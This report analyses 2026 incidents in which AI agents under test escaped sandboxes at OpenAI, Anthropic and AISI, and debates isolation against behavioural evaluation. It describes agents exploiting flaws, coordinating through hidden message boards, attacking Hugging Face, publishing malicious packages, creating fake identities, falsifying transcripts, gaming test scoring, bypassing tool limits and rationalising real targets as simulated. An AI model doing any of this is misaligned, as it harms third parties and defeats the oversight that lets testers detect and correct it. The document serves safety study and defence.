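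Anthropic also gave agents a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox, which gave them an alternative to exploiting a weakness or abandoning the task. The rate at which agents reached outside the sandbox fell by 7 to 33 points. A third measure, auto mode, checks an agent's actions before they run. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*, reports that auto mode blocked 96% to 100% of the misaligned cases in offline replays.

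That last figure is probably optimistic. A live agent might try another route after being blocked, which a recorded one can't do. Anthropic also used Siren both to tune auto mode and to test it, and a filter tends to do best on the kind of case it was tuned on.

With all three remedies in place, the models reached outside the sandbox in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use disappeared in five of the six models, and 杨 reports a rate of 0.1%, or about two scenarios, for the sixth, Mythos 5.

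The Siren experiment shows how much instructions help when isolation has already failed. It can't support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules "do more than any wall", because Anthropic had deliberately weakened every isolation barrier in it. 杨 reports Anthropic's warning that instructions don't replace proper configuration and patching. Instructions help least in the runs that should worry a tester most, where an agent has decided to ignore them or is following instructions that someone else planted.

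### Why these are not real-world rates

In ordinary use, an agent reaches outside its sandbox only if the sandbox has a weakness it can get through, there is something useful outside, and the agent tries to get it. Siren supplies the first two conditions in every scenario so that it can measure how often the agent tries. Nobody has good figures for how often those two conditions occur in ordinary use, but suppose, using invented rates, that one sandbox in 100 has such a weakness and one task in 20 has something useful outside. An agent that reaches outside in 30% of Siren's scenarios would then do so in about 1.5 of every 10,000 ordinary runs.

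Comparisons between models are safer because every model met the same scenarios, but they could still mislead if some models recognised the test more often than others. *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026) reports Anthropic's caution that its newer models may be more careful because they suspect a test. 杨 reports that Anthropic hasn't fully established why they improved, though training examples about respecting boundaries may have helped. The same question has come up over AISI's cyber tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model but disagree about whether training or test awareness explains later models' better conduct.

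Anthropic's automated audits offer some evidence on whether suspicion could account for the whole improvement, though they use different scenarios. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal states suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a real choice. For Mythos 5.1 the share was 35%.

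If each model suspected a test in the same share of runs in Siren as in the audits, and never misused anything when it did, the rate of misaligned use in the remaining runs would be about 20% for Mythos 5.1 and at most 3% for Mythos 5.2. The newer model would then be better behaved. But a routine job in an oddly leaky sandbox, with the missing password just outside, may look much more like a test than the average audit does. If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 95% of its runs, its rate in the others could be as high as 32%.

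The audit figures are not enough to distinguish between these cases. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic measures how often its models suspect a test but offers little or no estimate of how that suspicion changes their behaviour. One could check this directly by running the same scenarios with the model's internal sense of being tested reduced, or with more convincing surroundings, and comparing the rates.

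### What a clean result can support

A sandbox is secure only if there is no route across its boundary, so a single crossing shows that it is not. A run without a crossing is much weaker evidence that the sandbox is secure, and how strong that evidence is depends on how likely the agent was to find a weakness if there was one.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a sandbox has a certain kind of flaw, and sets an agent to look for it. If the agent always finds such flaws, a failed search lowers that chance to zero. If it finds them 40% of the time, as Opus 4.5 did with the middle group of tasks, a failed search lowers the chance only to about 6%. If it never finds them, as with Opus 4.5 and the hardest group, the chance stays at 10%. Finding a flaw would raise the chance to 100%.

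Planted weaknesses test how well an agent searches for flaws. If it can't find a flaw the tester knows about, its failure to find others gives no reassurance. Mythos Preview's results make a failed search by that model stronger evidence that the isolation holds than one by Opus 4.5, at least for flaws like the planted ones. Undiscovered flaws may be different, partly because easy ones tend to be found first.

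For example, Smalley (October 2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security company AIR had found a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product for running code in isolation. An agent could have used the flaw to send data to destinations not on the approved list. Nobody had planted it, and a benchmark of known container weaknesses wouldn't have included it.

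Testers can look for such flaws by having the agent attack the sandbox they actually use. Anthropic tells pre-release models to try to escape from the virtual machines that hold its high-risk tests, so that it can patch whatever they find. Such a test needs a second barrier that doesn't depend on the first. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview escaped from a restricted sandbox as instructed and reached the open internet.

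In its transcript review, Anthropic found misconfigurations but no case of Claude breaking through the boundary of the company's own sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside systems. This is weaker evidence about the boundary than a deliberate attack would provide, because most agents in ordinary evaluations weren't trying to get out. A weak boundary that few agents had tested might have produced the same result.

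The scenarios also limit what the tests can show about inclination. With all three remedies, five models each produced 1,700 results with no misaligned use, but the scenarios share 26 environments. If the results were all independent, the upper bound on each model's rate of misaligned use would be near 0.2%. In the extreme case where the environment alone decided the outcome, there would be only 26 independent results per model, and the bound would be about 11%. The right bound is presumably somewhere between the two, and it applies only to temptations like the ones Anthropic thought of.

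When an agent crosses the sandbox boundary in a test, its conduct can also be open to interpretation, since it may have reasoned that nothing in the environment was real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend against excusing the conduct on those grounds. In their simulated replications of AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

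## What happened when isolation failed in real evaluations?

In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI acted against real organisations. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws to escape a closed sandbox. A misconfiguration gave Anthropic's agents internet access, while AISI had given its agents access on purpose. In all three cases, the agents were still trying to complete the tasks their testers had set. Anthropic reported another group of less serious cases in October.

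### A shared package service at OpenAI

In July OpenAI was measuring how well two models could attack software: GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do.

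According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container with no direct route to the internet. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI ran an internal package service with internet access that fetched packages from public libraries. Many runs used the same login for this service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that the service didn't keep different users' activity separate. An agent could therefore see what other agents were downloading and leave things for them to find.

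Agents were misusing the package service by May, during training. On 8 May, one had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files that it couldn't reach, though OpenAI hadn't intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to make the service fetch the files, but it stored a file there in the attempt. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database left a note in the service asking whether anyone had a copy. Others soon found such notes and added their own. The shared login allowed all this, so the agents didn't have to exploit any flaw to create a message board.

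| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another | – |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in the package service | Around this time, a team saw the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service and scanned the internal network | An alert led responders to the test, but on-call staff advised that it could continue |
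| 4–7 July | Used the service so heavily that it failed | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | – |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets | – |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
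| 20 July | – | Staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack |

The clearest missed warning came in late May, seven weeks before OpenAI stopped the tests, when the team saw the notes and the forbidden internet access, the two problems behind the July incident. Agents kept using the message board and the route to the internet throughout June. In early July, responders removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the functions that agents had exploited. But the leaders of incident response didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The rebuilt service still connected the sandboxes to one another and to the internet, and agents found new flaws in it within two days.

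The delay may also have affected the research model, because OpenAI trained it while the board and the internet route were available. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that out-of-bounds probing had become more common as training went on. The model had sometimes earned a reward for work it completed that way. Poor isolation during training can therefore make a model more likely to test the boundary later.

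### How the agents reached Hugging Face

On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their containers. One then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent got out instead by exploiting the package service, which those controls treated as trusted.

Over the next few days, agents found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed publicly. They used these credentials and flaws in the company's systems to run code on 41 production servers, download four private code repositories and gain administrator-level access to a cluster of machines.

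OpenAI did not stop the attack. A large share of the agents stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

The alert on 19 July came more than eleven days after agents had regained internet access, and it concerned a different attack. Agents had attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, in some cases using keys and tools that earlier agents had left in the package service. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored with an outside company, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials. Hugging Face might have made the connection to OpenAI anyway, because its own investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's package service.

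### What 1,200 agents were trying to do

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote before acting, and a copy of the main message board.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model.

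Most had started with a task that couldn't be done. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve through the specified flaw. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

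OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had more reasoning tokens available. Raising token budgets may therefore also lead to more attempts to cross the sandbox boundary.

One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but they thought it would help the group.

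OpenAI says the agents were trying to find solutions online. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym scored its tasks, because many were already confident that their own task had no solution. METR's account fits the messages better, though the agents were trying to cheat on either account.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR found errors in these agents' work and couldn't rule out deliberate deception. The totals are therefore estimates, although an error of a few dozen agents wouldn't change the overall finding.

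### What was left of the evaluation

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out together how ExploitGym generates its flags. This undermined the test, because they could produce the right answer to any task without breaking into anything.

The agents hesitated to submit these answers because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed a scorer would check their transcripts for the specified flaw. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such check. According to METR, the agents could have scored perfectly just by submitting the strings, and anyone who looked only at the results would have credited the models with extraordinary hacking skill. METR didn't closely examine the agents' final submissions, so the effect on the actual scores is unknown.

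Other behaviour could have made the scores too low. Some agents risked their own tasks to gather information for the group, for example by trying to shut down the program they were supposed to attack. The runs also weren't independent, since hundreds of agents shared tools and findings.

The transcripts became less reliable. At least 96 of them, about 7%, contained false entries, because agents had found a way to make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test of the technique, and the preparations for it remained visible in the transcript, but METR couldn't exclude subtler cases. OpenAI states that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received.

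The agents had interfered with the software that executes commands, so the log entry was already false when it was stored. Storing logs where nobody can alter them wouldn't have prevented this. A tester needs a second record from somewhere the agent can't control, such as the host or the network.

Agents also tried to make the tasks easier. They placed altered software in the package service under the name of a trusted test program so that the evaluation would load it. OpenAI found no evidence that any run loaded it. If one had, a single agent could have changed the test for other agents.

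### OpenAI's hardening plan

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely. Responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and they disabled 311 storage areas that had served as message boards. OpenAI then removed the package service from that research environment and required a microVM for every run there. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.

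The longer-term plan covers both the sandboxes and the response to warnings:

- High-risk runs may not reach the internet directly or through another service. At most they get a cached supply of web content that specific tasks need.
- Two separate sets of network controls enforce this, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster, and a run can't change its own boundary.
- OpenAI will isolate, restrict or replace any supporting service that a sandbox can still reach.
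- Its own models will regularly attack the research environments to look for weaknesses.
- Monitors will read the agents' reasoning and actions, with the goal of alerting staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity.

The restrictions on supporting services most directly address the cause. Requiring virtual machines would not have been enough, because two agents had already taken control of theirs. The rule about pausing reverses the decision staff made on 27 June, when they had an explanation for the alert and let the test continue. The rule still depends on someone responding, so OpenAI is working on software that would end a run if nobody does.

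OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a new evaluation, using the instructions and harness from its products cut attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, though OpenAI describes this result as preliminary. Both results are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well the safeguards work, because OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for.

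### An open connection that nobody knew about

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cyber evaluations for signs that Claude had reached the internet from a test that should have been isolated. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. Four had attacked the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

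The models were supposed to stay inside a simulated network. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside partner that built the environments, had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither knew that the connection was open. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access and set no limits on where to look for the flag. When a model couldn't reach its simulated target, or found a promising lead elsewhere, nothing stopped it from trying real systems.

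Anthropic reported a fourth incident on 9 September.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that its targets were real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them | Kept concluding that everything was simulated |
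| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually recognised that the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic hasn't yet analysed this run in the same depth |

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed the incidents during the runs, although each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, but the two affected companies that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't detected the intrusions.

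Anthropic had started a company-wide security drive that same April, which included blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. It later acknowledged that the drive had not covered evaluations, especially those in outside environments. Anthropic's own network was better protected than the partner's, where its models were running with fewer safeguards.

The company stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the first day of the review, identified the three incidents the next day and notified those affected on 27 July. It then paused outside tests of pre-release models, moved its own high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes and drew up rules for evaluators.

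### The search for more incidents

The first search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August, while collecting material for an independent review by METR. One contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%. Claude read those and found the four known incidents, but nothing else of similar or greater severity.

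This makes it unlikely that many similar break-ins went undiscovered, but the search could still have missed individual cases. Claude read only the transcripts that the first scan flagged, and a transcript can mislead Claude. When Anthropic tried a new monitor on the known incidents, the monitor missed the one involving Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated.

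The first count gave a rate of 1 run in 23,500. The fourth incident brings the number of affected runs to seven, but the missed transcripts also add to the total number of runs, so the corrected rate isn't known. Neither rate measures how often Claude misbehaves when it reaches the real internet, which would require counting only the runs in which it got there.

### From operational failure to misconduct

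In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The prompt had told the models they were in a simulation, and the models had said so too. By September, the company no longer thought this explanation was adequate, because it had tested how Mythos 5 came to believe it was in a simulation.

Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its commands one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated such evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. It could evidently recognise a real system, but it rarely did so during the task.

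Anthropic also replayed the transcript from two intermediate points with stronger evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to write that its surroundings might be real, but it continued about as often. When told outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it searched for a simulated alternative.

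Reminders of the task's scope had a large effect that faded quickly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. A run of many hours is long enough for the effect to fade.

The replays also weakened one of July's more hopeful findings. Anthropic had pointed out that its newest model stopped by itself when it realised its target was real. When researchers replayed that transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

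Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been sealed. According to the later analysis, the models also behaved badly once they had an open connection.

### Internet access by design at AISI

AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would. Each agent worked in a virtual machine that separated it from AISI's other systems. That boundary held, and AISI found no attempt to break out of it or to attack AISI's infrastructure.

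Between 25 and 28 July, the agents misused their access by taking 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and created several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

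If those two models account for all ten runs, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not nine independent decisions, because most of the actions belonged to one line of activity and some later agents built on what an earlier one had left online.

AISI noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI had no monitor that followed the evaluation itself, so detection depended partly on chance. The agent was using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and an ordinary connection might not have triggered an alert.

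Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI's technical account lists five factors that may have contributed. One is that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do on the internet. AISI is now adding detailed network controls, already used in all its other evaluations, to its cyber tests. It is also adding a live monitor and better checks that each task is solvable, and auditing past evaluations for similar conduct. The main changes don't include a stronger virtual machine, which wouldn't have prevented any of the 19 actions.

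### Milder cases on real websites

The incidents up to August all came from tests of hacking ability, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar conduct elsewhere. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less serious conduct in a wider range of work, including the company's own everyday use of Claude. It groups the cases into four kinds:

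- Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
- It got round a restriction to reach data that required payment or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own web-fetching tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company considers the real-world impact minimal and the conduct much less severe than in the earlier incidents. To protect the organisations, it named none of them and left out many details, so outsiders can't easily check that judgement.

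In these cases Claude was allowed to use the live web as part of the work, and most of the restrictions it ignored were set by the websites. The exception is the fetching tool, whose limits were part of Anthropic's set-up. Those limits failed in much the same way as lists of forbidden commands do.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in response. In August, it had made a closed network the default only for cyber evaluations. The wider ban removes the risk to real websites during tests, but it makes tests of web research somewhat less realistic because they now need saved or simulated pages. It doesn't address internal use, where agents may need the live web to do their jobs.

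### The cases compared by cause

| Case | Cause | Intended boundary | What was open | Who noticed, and when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, July | Exploited flaws | Separate sandboxes with no direct internet access | A package service that all of them could reach | Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July; OpenAI's alert came on 19 July |
| Anthropic, July and September reports | Misconfiguration | A simulated network with no internet | The whole internet | Anthropic, in later reviews, up to seven months afterwards |
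| AISI, August report | Permitted access | A virtual machine with internet access for downloading tools | The whole internet | AISI's general security monitoring, after three days |
| Anthropic, October report | Permitted access, plus a tool limit that Claude got round | Use of the live web within the rules of websites and tools | Real websites, including their forms and servers | Anthropic, which reported the cases on 9 October |

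A simple check before the run, requesting an outside website from inside the sandbox, would have exposed only the misconfiguration in Irregular's environment, where the page would have loaded. The same request from one of OpenAI's containers would have failed, as intended, and the tester would have concluded that the sandbox was sealed. Finding the route through the package service would have taken a deliberate search for flaws. At AISI, the page would have loaded, as expected.

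Stronger barriers between the sandbox and its host would have helped least. They might have slowed the OpenAI agents that took over their virtual machines, but the other organisations' agents had no need to attack the host. None of the three organisations had a monitor that could watch the tests live and stop them. OpenAI and AISI learned of the failures from general security tools, and Anthropic found out only by rereading old transcripts.

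The numbers of affected runs are a poor guide to which company's models are safest. About 700 of OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents joined an attack. Anthropic counted seven affected runs among 141,006 runs and the transcripts it first missed, and AISI counted 10 among 122. Mythos 5 accounted for one of the affected runs in Anthropic's review, which covered several models and many runs that may never have reached the internet. At AISI, where every agent was online from the start, nine of the model's 43 runs were apparently affected.

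## Would strong enough isolation make behavioural evaluation unnecessary?

People who studied the 2026 incidents disagree about how much to blame the models. Some security engineers think that OpenAI's agents got out because OpenAI designed the environment badly, and that the remedy is to design it well. Some AI safety researchers reply that models with the same motives will keep finding ways out and will do harm wherever they have real access. A third view is that a model with a good enough record needs little isolation.

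### The case for better sandboxes

In *The Sandboxing Manifesto*, the aim of isolation is to replace the question "do I trust this agent?" with "do I trust this specification?" An agent's behaviour depends on text it read seconds ago, so its past conduct may be a poor guide to its next command. A specification doesn't change with what the agent reads, and engineers can try to prove it wrong. People open unfamiliar web pages on the same basis, without checking whether the author is honest.

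*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) applies this thinking to OpenAI's July incident. Horatau points out that engineers have struggled with sandboxes for over 30 years. Browser makers now assume that an attacker will eventually break the sandbox, so they add more layers and monitoring to limit the damage. In his view, OpenAI didn't make that assumption. It took a model trained to find and exploit flaws, told it to be persistent, and put it in an environment that wasn't built for hostile code.

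Horatau's best evidence is that some of the steps took little skill. The agents needed no exploit to create their message board. After they first took over the package service, the clean-up left secret key material where anything in the environment could read it, and on 19 July an agent used it to regain administrator access. Horatau concludes that most of what OpenAI presented as the model's capability depended on both the model and its environment.

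In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) reports another ordinary lapse. When OpenAI rebuilt the package service in July, it didn't patch a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that the danger is political, because self-serving hype about AI going rogue steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

Known isolation practices, applied in full, would almost certainly have contained the agents in Anthropic's misconfigured environments, since a closed network would have been enough. They would plausibly have contained OpenAI's agents too, because a package store with no internet connection and no shared write access would have removed both the message board and the way out that those agents used.

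Full isolation is difficult to achieve. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* recommends familiar measures, such as narrow credentials, quick repairs, thorough monitoring and no shared kernel for untrusted work, but warns that engineers now have to close holes that used to look harmless. For example, after OpenAI removed the first message board, agents wrote messages in directory names.

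Even a virtual machine, the standard advice for risky work, may not be enough. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) cites an experiment by the security company Trail of Bits in which the model GPT-5.6-Cyber broke out of an off-the-shelf virtual machine often enough to remove the experimenter's doubts. Ordinary virtual machines have many features an agent can attack, including the display. This is a good reason to use stripped-down machines such as Firecracker, but it also means that accepted practice may not contain newer agents.

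OpenAI responded by requiring controls that are independent of one another. Its outbound network controls in July trusted the package service, so an agent that took over the service did not need to defeat them. If the outer controls trust nothing inside the sandbox or attached to it, an agent needs a separate flaw to get past them. Independence is hard to achieve because two controls may still accept the same administrator account or depend on the same mistaken assumption about which systems are connected.

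Whether the isolation is strong enough also depends on the agent. A container may hold a model that can't exploit kernel flaws but not a successor that can. Judging the isolation therefore requires evaluating what each model can do.

### What a permission leaves undecided

Sealing the sandbox works for an agent that needs nothing from outside, but most useful agents need something, such as a code repository, a customer's account or a search engine. iximiuz Labs warns that limited network access quickly becomes full internet access. Security engineers can try to fix that, but it is harder to stop an agent from misusing access it was deliberately given. At AISI, the virtual machine was not breached and the internet access was deliberate, yet Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

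The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) says that sandboxing determines whether an agent can reach a resource, while authority determines what the agent may do with it. In its example, an agent's permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI wants each permission to specify the person the agent acts for, the action, the resource and the conditions. An agent that delegates work could reduce the authority it passes on but not increase it.

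This is probably the security engineers' best answer, because it turns many questions about an agent's behaviour into permissions that software can check. Permission rules could have let AISI's agents download tools while blocking them from opening accounts or posting to other people's projects. But someone has to think of each rule in advance, and an action that is harmless on its own may be harmful as part of a series.

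Docker's *17,600 Actions* lists this last problem as a separate danger, since thousands of individually plausible actions can hide behaviour that has diverged from the task. It recommends judging whole sequences of actions against policy and expected behaviour. Docker is best known for containers, yet this is a form of behavioural evaluation, performed while the agent works.

The cryptographer Green points out that putting each agent in its own sandbox doesn't stop agents from influencing one another. OpenAI's agents, each in a separate sandbox, left one another instructions that changed what the recipients did. OpenAI's alignment researchers have also found that models will spread planted, self-copying instructions from agent to agent, although Green hasn't seen this happen outside research.

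In a passage quoted on Willison's weblog, Green calls these "the two halves of a worm" (a worm is malicious software that spreads by itself). He argues that everything needed for a worm would be in place if email, Slack or shared documents replaced the package service and people's personal agents replaced the test runs.

OpenAI could remove the shared package service because agents didn't need one another's files to do their tasks, but an agent whose job is to answer email can't do it without email. Even if every agent stayed inside its own sandbox, instructions could still spread between them through the messages they were allowed to send.

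It is uncertain how easily this would happen. Most of OpenAI's agents ran on the same model and had similar impossible tasks, so they had unusually good reason to act on each other's notes. An evaluation could measure how often agents obey and forward such instructions. If each affected agent sends them to ten others, an outbreak grows if more than one in ten recipients do this and shrinks if fewer do. A message filter would lower the number of messages that arrive, but the spread would still depend partly on how the agents behave.

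### Two alignment failures

Anthropic's diagnosis of 31 August 2026 accepted part of both arguments. The company attributed its incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment failures, which it described as preliminary findings:

- Motivated reasoning. When the models met evidence of the real internet, they may have interpreted it in a way that let them go on believing they were in a simulation.
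- Recklessness. The models were willing to take harmful actions on the real internet for the narrow goal of solving a test.

A closed network would have prevented the incidents but would not have changed either tendency. A model that explains away inconvenient evidence may do the same when working on a customer's live database, where the connection must stay open for it to do its job.

Anthropic suspects that training is part of the cause. Some training tasks reward a model for cheating, or can't be solved without it. To test this, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments with such defects. They then put it in scenarios resembling the OpenAI and AISI incidents, with another language model generating the results of every command. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated infrastructure, and it would also tamper with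 its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave to the same degree.

The comparison is good evidence that this kind of training can cause the conduct. It is weaker evidence that it caused the real incidents, because the researchers trained the model on a high concentration of faulty tasks. Anthropic says that cheating in training isn't the only cause. But the faults were common. When the company froze changes to its training environments in April, it flagged over 10% of those in use for problems that included rewarded cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

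In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the OpenAI incident, calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will try their hardest to find holes. She wants researchers, companies and governments to develop a science and minimum standards for training models that aren't motivated to cheat.

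Cotra's forecast could prove too pessimistic for sealed tests, because defenders have capable models too. Anthropic has used its own models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview. Defenders can also remove services, which leaves agents with fewer to attack.

However, events soon after the incidents supported Cotra's view. Green reports that in September, two months after OpenAI began hardening its systems, it paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had reached an outside chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses. When agents need live services, defenders can't remove the target, and Cotra's concern about motives fully applies.

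### Can a good record justify a weaker sandbox?

A company may have seen a model do an enormous amount of work without serious harm, while every restriction made the model slower or less useful. It could then reasonably prefer to relax isolation and spend its effort elsewhere.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude now routinely has enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service. The company would have rejected this level of access outright a year earlier, but it has made its developers more productive. Anthropic divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. Training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows with the model's abilities and access.

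Anthropic doesn't conclude that isolation can be weaker, because it divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it would do. If better training makes a failure ten times less likely but wider access makes it twenty times as damaging, the expected harm doubles. The company would see fewer failures and might think its agents had become safer.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

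Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing.

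A low rating of this kind doesn't justify much relaxation. It concerns catastrophes, and a model can break into a company without coming close to causing one. Mythos 5, one of the models the *Risk Report* covers, took most of the unsanctioned actions at AISI. The rating also applies only while the models remain limited. Anthropic's first claim in the *Risk Report* is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but the report also lists a limitation of its argument, which is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

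METR accepted a low-risk finding about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 partly because of the models' limited capabilities, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A year later, that reason looked weaker in at least one area. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. This suggests that a developer can misjudge when its models have become too capable for an assumption to hold, although the threshold doesn't measure the ability to escape from a sandbox.

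As models become more capable, the same evaluation score can justify less access. Suppose two successive models each misbehave in 1 of 1,000 runs, but the second can exploit sandbox flaws that the first couldn't. The second needs a stronger sandbox despite having the same score, so a tester should repeat the isolation tests before giving it the same access as the first.

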